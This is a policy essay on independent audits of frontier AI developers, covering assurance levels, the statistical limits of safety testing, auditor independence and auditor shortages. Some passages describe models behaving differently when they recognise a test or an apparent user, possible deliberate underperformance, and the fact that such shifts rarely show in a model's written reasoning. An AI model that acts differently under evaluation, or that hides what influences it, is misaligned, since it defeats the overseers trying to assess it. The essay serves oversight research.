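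An auditor will find it harder to confirm that a company's list of models is complete. The company could leave out a model that only its own staff use, by accident or on purpose. The auditor can compare the list with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as its computing bills, because running a large model takes a lot of chips. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a bank to confirm a client's balance.

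An auditor needs more than records to judge whether a company's framework is adequate. Suppose the framework requires the company to add safeguards once a model can help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous virus. The auditor can run experiments to see whether the company's test would detect that ability and whether the safeguards would hold. But the auditor can't determine by experiment whether the threshold comes too late, because that depends on who is likely to attempt an attack and how much risk the public should accept.

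An auditor can find specific flaws, such as a framework with no plan for stolen model weights or a test so easy that every model passes. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in a leading lab's monitoring of its own AI agents. But an auditor who finds no flaws may have missed them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. This would make the assessment more independent, but the verdict would depend more on which auditor the company hired.

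An auditor judging whether a model is safe has to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how people will use it. It is much easier to show that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a nerve agent, the safeguards have failed, and a second tester can confirm it by repeating the prompt. A tester whose requests are refused a thousand times knows only that those thousand prompts didn't work.

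### What each kind of access adds

Most outside assessors still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Anyone with an account can query a model and find many of its failures. But assessors can learn little from queries alone about why a model refuses a request. The refusal might come from the model's training or from a separate filter, which the developer could change the next day.

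An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine its weights, the computations it performs as it answers, and the full text of any reasoning it writes first. The auditor can also switch off the filters or retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and then test what it can do. This matters because anyone who stole the weights could remove the same safeguards.

Internal documents can show how the company ran a test and which results it left out. Written answers from the company can also help. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. But METR had to trust that OpenAI's answers were honest.

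Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the documents. An engineer might explain that the team rushed a test or that a manager overruled its concerns, which the minutes are unlikely to mention. Employees may be more open if their managers are not in the room.

When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it had access to training metrics, test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing use and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's account of this access. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

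Readers can't check most of the evidence behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. But the contract let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR says that even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

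Redactions matter more if a penalty depends on the report. A newspaper reader may be willing to trust METR, but a court deciding on a fine should see the evidence. A law that gives officials only a redacted report, as the Illinois act does, makes it harder for them to act on what the auditor found.

### The four assurance levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues indicate how much an auditor has to take on trust. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with biological weapons and that nobody at the company uses a version without safeguards. Applied to that claim, the levels would work roughly like this:

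- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. It could rule out obvious failures in the version it tested, but it would have to trust the company that customers and staff use the same version.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and a wider view of risks across the company, so it relies less on the company's statements. By reading records and questioning staff, it could probably rule out an honest mistake, such as a research team that kept using an old version without safeguards. It might miss a version that managers had hidden.
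- **AAL-3** would have the auditor take still less for granted and look at the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. It might search the usage logs itself instead of accepting a summary of them. That would expose many simple lies, though an elaborate deception could still succeed.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception serious enough to matter. In this example, it would have to establish that no unprotected version was running anywhere, even on computers the company had never mentioned.

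Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons, and call for research and pilot projects to change that. Auditors therefore could not yet comply with a law that required them to guarantee that a developer had not deceived them.

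Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding at any level may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, at intervals and use automated monitoring for fast-changing ones. A certificate that simply lasted one year would be reasonable for a committee's procedures but not for a model that the developer updates every week.

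### What 10,000 clean trials can show

Even with complete access, an auditor can't test every possible use of a model. Suppose it runs 10,000 trials representative of real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The auditor can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound at that confidence level is about 3/*n*.

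The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. But if it is 3 in 10,000 and people use the model 100 million times a day, the model will fail 30,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails no more than once a day, the auditor would need 300 million trials without a failure, which is equal to three days of public use.

The same rule explains why high reliability takes many trials to measure. Even after 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 percent. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths to measure 99 percent reliability. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1 percent, because a model that failed a broken task would look less reliable than it was.

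This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the auditor wrote 100 prompts and made 100 slight variations of each. If the model always treated variations of a prompt alike, the auditor would have only 100 independent trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 3 percent, or 3 million failures a day.

The wording of prompts can also distort an audit's results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI systems admit that they are AI. When asked directly, the 17 text models did so at rates ranging from 8 to 92 percent. Question phrasing explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in responses, compared with 10 to 18 percent for the choice of model. An auditor who wrote every question in the same style could easily misjudge how a model behaves with the public.

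A representative sample of an AI system's uses would contain very few attacks. If one use in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, a random sample of 10,000 uses would include about one. Auditors therefore search for prompts that get past the safeguards, as an attacker would. This is a better way to find dangerous failures, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Anthropic says the failure rates from its own research may make a model seem safer than another only because the researchers didn't find the scenario that would have made it fail. They were looking for interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to the models they were working with. Anthropic adds that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which would bias even a large and varied sample.

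### Models that recognize the user

A model may also change its behavior depending on who seems to be using it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this effect with Transluce, a research lab that develops ways to examine AI systems. They mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can include the user's email address in the text the model reads.

The researchers created 280 user profiles in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. They placed each person's name, email address and occupation where Claude would see them. For each task, they used the same set of about 100 items with every profile, so that only the identity changed.

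There were four tasks. The model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded answers written by an AI, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest.

The average effects were small. With the well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests at about the same rate.

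Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the behavior is almost certainly an accident of training.

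Models other than Claude Sonnet also showed the effect. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user appeared to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The people who produced the largest effect differed between models, so an auditor couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

Two smaller findings suggest that an auditor who logs in with a work email address may see different behavior from what the public sees. An invented employee of Redwood Research produced the second-largest overall change among all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but ranked only 37th on Claude. In another experiment, Claude became less confident when the researchers told it that the user's job was testing AI assistants for misbehavior. Auditors could use ordinary-looking accounts for some tests, but they might then miss how a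 model treats powerful or well-known people.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have exposed the effect. In the main experiments, an AI judge found explicit reasoning about the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning. Such remarks have become rarer in newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30 percent of its reasoning texts, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3 percent, yet their behavior changed too. In 2025, METR relied partly on an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such a review is less reassuring if newer models no longer write down what influences them.

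However, the study mostly measured how models answered fixed prompts, including questions about themselves, and not how well they performed critical tasks. The researchers hand-picked the well-known AI figures and deliberately included many safety researchers. In a pilot, they found no effect on several tasks that were more objective, such as judging whether another AI had cheated. The changes they found were fairly harmless. The study gives auditors a good reason to vary the identities they use, but it is not evidence that models hide dangerous abilities from them.

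### Models that outgrow their tests

A developer can avoid many of these problems if it can show that its model isn't capable of causing the harm. If a model can't plan a cyberattack, it matters much less who is asking. But to make this argument, the developer needs tests that the model fails, and such tests are becoming scarce.

METR's best-known measure of capability is the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human times. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for ten hours.

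According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and METR had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't complete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

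Harder tasks take more work to build because someone has to do them first. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 30 hours would use 4,500 hours of skilled work, more than two years for a full-time employee. METR has had to estimate many of the times instead. Its January 2026 set of 228 tasks included 31 that would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those.

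An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what that task set could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relying on a report in The Decoder, says METR put the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. An auditor could conclude from this that the model was very capable, but could not determine the limits of its abilities.

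METR's November update added much longer tasks and tasks that require judgment, which are harder to score. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Judgment matters for some of the gravest risks, such as AI that automates AI research. If auditors tested only tasks with a clear right answer, they might overestimate how close a model was to doing that work.

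A model's score in one field may reveal little about its ability in another. METR found that models had similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required them to operate a computer by sight. A coding score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model could help in a biology laboratory.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual models' scores. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the typical difference between people could lengthen or shorten each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

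Estimated time horizons also depend on technical choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modeling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting two minutes and tasks lasting 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold rise from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

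These uncertainties would cause trouble if a law set a limit on capability. Suppose a model needed special approval once its time horizon passed 180 minutes. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, so the model would have been exempt. In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and testing software, and its new estimate was 214 minutes, with a range of 117 to 480, so the same model would have needed approval.

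### Which findings could carry a legal penalty

A penalty is fair only if the developer could have known what would break the rule and another competent auditor, given the same evidence, would probably agree that the developer broke it. Many findings about compliance meet both conditions. It is reasonable to fine a developer that skipped a promised test, launched a model before the required sign-off, misreported a result or refused access. A judge could examine the records years later, even if the developer had retired the model.

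A dangerous behavior that a second team can reproduce is also strong evidence. It could justify an order to fix the problem, or a temporary halt if the possible harm were grave enough. But legislators should be careful about fining a developer whenever someone defeats its safeguards, because a determined expert could probably do the same to its rivals' models. Such fines would also give developers a reason to hire lax auditors. Fines would be fairer if they depended on how serious the harm was, how much effort the attack took, and what the developer did once it knew.

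It is harder to punish a company fairly for having inadequate safeguards than for omitting something the law requires. If the law requires every framework to include a plan for stolen weights, an auditor can report that the plan is missing and a regulator can impose a fine. But if an auditor thinks the safeguards are too weak, another expert might disagree. In that case, it would be better to require the company to adopt the auditor's recommendation or explain publicly why it hasn't, as the EU already does with large online platforms. A weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it could let such a judgment start the process for suspending a model.

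An auditor can truthfully certify that a particular version of a model passed particular safety tests on a particular date, at a stated assurance level. That might help a developer show in court that it took reasonable care, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe for 100 million uses a day. Passing the tests therefore shouldn't give the developer broad protection from lawsuits, and a victim should still be able to argue that the tests missed something obvious.

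No auditor can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law that literally required such proof before release would block every frontier model. Supporters of approval can reasonably argue that this uncertainty is a reason to keep a model off the market, and that the burden of proof should fall on the company that stands to profit. But a workable law would have to accept some remaining risk. Auditors can help estimate that risk, but legislators or regulators would have to decide how much of it the public should accept.

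## Whether auditors stay independent of those they audit

A company that must be audited usually chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor may lose the client by finding too many faults, and a reputation for leniency may bring in new ones. The Illinois act bars financial interests between auditor and developer and fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can still hire a different auditor for the next.

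Supporters of audits care about auditor independence because an audit is worthless if the auditor is beholden to the company it audits. But most ways of protecting that independence give the government more say over who audits, what auditors earn or whether they keep working. This concerns opponents of licensing because that control would make it easier to turn a mandatory audit into a license later.

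### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the readings to the regulator.

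Auditors needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, because plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

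The sample was all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
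4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from a more honest set of auditors.

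About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that each change depends on the others. An assigned auditor might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings would do little if plants could reward leniency with more work. The money came from research funds, so the experiment didn't test whether a government would keep paying.

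### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a license did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose their auditors and nobody checked the readings. Ball's safe harbor scheme and both federal texts rely on the same threat to keep verifiers honest. That threat would work better if officials regularly re-checked a random sample of audits, instead of waiting for a disaster to reveal a careless audit.

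Re-checking is harder for AI than for pollution, however. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second AI auditor could likewise re-examine a developer's test records or repeat a safety test, but if two auditors disagree about whether safeguards are adequate, no measurement can show which is right. A bonus for accuracy would then reward auditors for predicting the second auditor's judgment.

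A lottery also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, but only a handful of organizations have audited frontier developers in any depth. An AI auditor may also learn secrets that a rival would pay a great deal for, which is less of a problem when auditors measure a textile plant's wastewater.

The plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on bad readings. An AI developer that faces only bad publicity has less to fear, so honest audits might change its conduct less.

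### Evaluators who work inside the company

Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An auditor who is always there is harder to fool this way. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan.

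Critics think daily contact with a company's staff would make auditors less impartial. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticize people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor captured in this way comes to see the company's choices as its staff do, without being bribed.

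Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. That access is hard to have without friendships with staff. Companies could rotate evaluators, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The second point seriously weakens the comparison, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Unlike a voluntary commitment, a law giving evaluators a right of access could fix this.

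METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence against the fear that AI companies will capture their auditors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

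METR then publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a related difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

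A thoroughly captured auditor probably would not have published that. But eleven weeks is a short time, and the effect Chiodo and Edwards fear might take years to appear.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

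In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says none of the assessors in OpenAI's pilot can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an engineer couldn't report a problem in confidence through the assessors. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

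Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This lets readers judge how much to trust its findings, though it won't help Apollo find anything.

### Who decides what the public can read

Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Krywko quotes Chiodo as saying that a company that starts by reserving such rights has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

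Redactions vary in how much they hide. In March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions related to Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving public understanding. Eight months later, in METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because details of how a company speeds up its research are evidence about risk but are also what its competitors most want to know.

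Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly ones. In the alternative, which Buck calls "evidence-laundering" without meaning it as an insult, an assessor turns private facts into a public conclusion, and readers have to trust the assessor's judgment as well as its honesty.

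Buck also describes a dilemma for assessors when a company withholds information. If they make their best guess, a company with unusually bad facts gains by hiding them, but if they assume the worst, the company can dismiss the assessors as ignorant. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor score for security partly because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible to them. A mandatory audit could partly avoid this dilemma, because an auditor legally entitled to see the evidence can fairly count a developer's refusal to show it against the developer.

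Redactions from the public version are different, because the auditor has seen the evidence. A judge or another neutral person could reasonably read the full report and settle disputes over what to remove. This would give the state a little more control, but only over publication.

### A small pool of experts

The people who can audit a frontier lab often know the people who work there. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they remain after disclosure. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' rules applied.

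Stricter independence rules would shrink an already small pool of auditors. Chiodo says an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and much of that experience exists only inside the labs. Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI before promoting audits. Auditors also move to labs, and one who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to be lenient with it. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long wait before an auditor could join the audited company would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it might also deter good candidates from auditing.

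The labs' worries about secrecy could make auditors less independent. According to *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters story, the companies have considered barring evaluators from working at several rival labs at once. That would protect secrets, but an evaluator tied to one lab would depend on it more. It would also prevent METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it does now, and leave fewer evaluators to choose from in a lottery.

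Outside funding can give auditors some independence. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can work without fees from the labs. It still depends on them for access. A reader of Buck's post compared this dependence to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at Enron because the client was too valuable to lose. Buck replied that Redwood Research could survive if developers shut it out. Survival would be much harder for an organization whose main work is inside the labs.

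Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also from Anthropic, says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

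### Ways of choosing and paying auditors

The main proposals differ in how far they separate auditors from developers and in what they hand to the state.

| Arrangement | Effect on independence | What the state would control |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Remove obvious ties, but the developer still chooses and pays | The definition of a conflict and the penalty for one |
| Random assignment | Developers can't shop for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | The list of eligible auditors |
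| Pool funded by a levy | The auditor's fee no longer comes from the client | The size of the fund and the fees |
| Public oversight board | Auditors risk punishment for bad work, if the board looks for it | Who may audit, and on what terms |
| Audits by public bodies | No fee or contract ties the auditor to the developer | The audit itself |

Assigning auditors by a genuine lottery takes the choice away from officials as well as developers, so an administration that disliked a developer couldn't send it the harshest auditor. The administration could still try to fill the list of eligible auditors with ones it liked, so the law should set the entry requirements and let rejected auditors appeal to a court. Some developers may accept not choosing their own auditor. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the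 most lenient one.

A levy could also partly address the complaint that audits favor large firms. If every covered developer paid 0.1 percent of its revenue, one that earned $500 million would pay $500,000, while Anthropic would pay $65 million at the annual revenue rate Kahn reported. Writing the percentage into the law would make it harder for officials to underfund the audits or threaten to do so.

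Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had also recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. An AI board with the same powers would leave this conflict of interest in place, though it could limit the damage by re-checking randomly chosen audits.

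The remaining option is for the government to do the audits. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. They found that public bodies do more of the work where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, while for radio devices they only assess the private auditors.

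Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, paid for by a mix of public funds and industry fees.

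However, their study describes who does audits in each industry and does not measure whether public auditors do them better. Aviation is also a licensing regime, so to avoid licensing AI, a legislature that copied its audits would have to leave out the power to withhold approval. Public auditors are independent of the developer, but they still answer to politicians, who fired CAISI's new head within days. Agencies may also want to buy the models they audit.

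The Gujarat combination, in which auditors are assigned by lottery, paid from a levy and re-checked at random, looks best for checking whether developers keep to their own frameworks. A public body such as CAISI could do the re-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and would need far fewer staff than if it audited every developer itself. Until there are enough auditors for a real lottery, re-checks could be added to the present arrangement, in which developers choose their own auditors.

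None of this amounts to licensing as long as a developer can release a model despite a bad report. But if a legislature later required models to pass an audit before release, the government would already control the list of auditors and their pay. Assigning auditors by lottery would then protect developers as well as the public, because officials could not choose who audited a particular company.

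## Auditor shortages, cost and delay

Random assignment works only if there are enough auditors to draw from. Opponents of audit laws say a shortage would hurt developers too, because they would have to wait for an auditor or pay whatever one asked. How much a shortage would slow AI development depends mainly on whether developers must be audited before releasing a model.

### Who could do the work

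Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six outside evaluators. METR works with both. In October, Anthropic also listed SecureBio and Accenture and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce are taking part in OpenAI's pilot. Several of the six are specialists, so they might struggle to cover all ten topics in an Illinois safety framework.

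METR had only 35 staff in August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise enough money to grow many times over but couldn't find the people. Despite its small staff, METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

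AI companies and auditors recruit from the same small group of people. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team there, who turned it down. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying that "very few people" can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

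A good evaluator is not automatically an auditor. METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything. Its recent work goes much deeper, but an Illinois auditor must also judge whether a company complied with its framework and assess the company's internal controls.

Illinois's audits of AI developers are due to start in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of an AI assurance company, consider three candidates to carry them out. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but would have to add expertise in frontier models. AI evaluators have that expertise but mostly test models. Standards bodies write methods and don't sign audit reports.

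The Malackowskis add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, which they call the one arrangement that the Illinois act forbids. This overstates the ban, because the act bars financial interests and a research partnership need not involve one.

Accountants and evaluators could also work together. Desai describes a service that the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, offers jointly with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. The service isn't designed for frontier developers, but a similar partnership could probably check whether a developer had kept its promises.

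NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators in May that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million. It wanted an independent study of whether enough auditors and standards could exist before any duty took effect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the law to create the supply of auditors, since firms have little reason to train them before anyone has to hire them.

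That is plausible for a modest audit with 18 months' notice. But the Illinois act has no exception for a developer that searches in good faith and can't find an auditor, so the developer would have to hope that the attorney general didn't sue. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for its IVO assessments, which would not start until a licensed IVO was available.

### Thirty models or six companies

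Suppose four teams are qualified to audit frontier developers and each works 48 weeks a year, for a total of 192 team-weeks. A queue would form if the audits required in a year took more than that.

Suppose the law requires an audit before every release, developers release 30 models a year, and each audit takes exactly six weeks. The audits would need 180 team-weeks, or 94 percent of capacity, but models would still queue because developers won't space their launches evenly. If models arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about ten weeks before an audit starts. Including the audit itself, the average delay would be about 16 weeks.

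When teams are this busy, small changes in supply or demand have a large effect on the wait. A fifth team would cut the average wait to about one week. With only four teams, the queue would keep growing if developers released more than 32 models a year.

Suppose instead that the law requires a yearly audit of each of six companies, and each audit takes one team 12 weeks. The audits would then take 72 team-weeks a year, or 38 percent of capacity. The companies can book their audits months ahead, so there doesn't have to be a queue.

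An audit may take longer than 12 weeks. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic covered a single subject, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). An audit of a whole safety framework might take twice as long, which would raise the share of capacity used to 75 percent.

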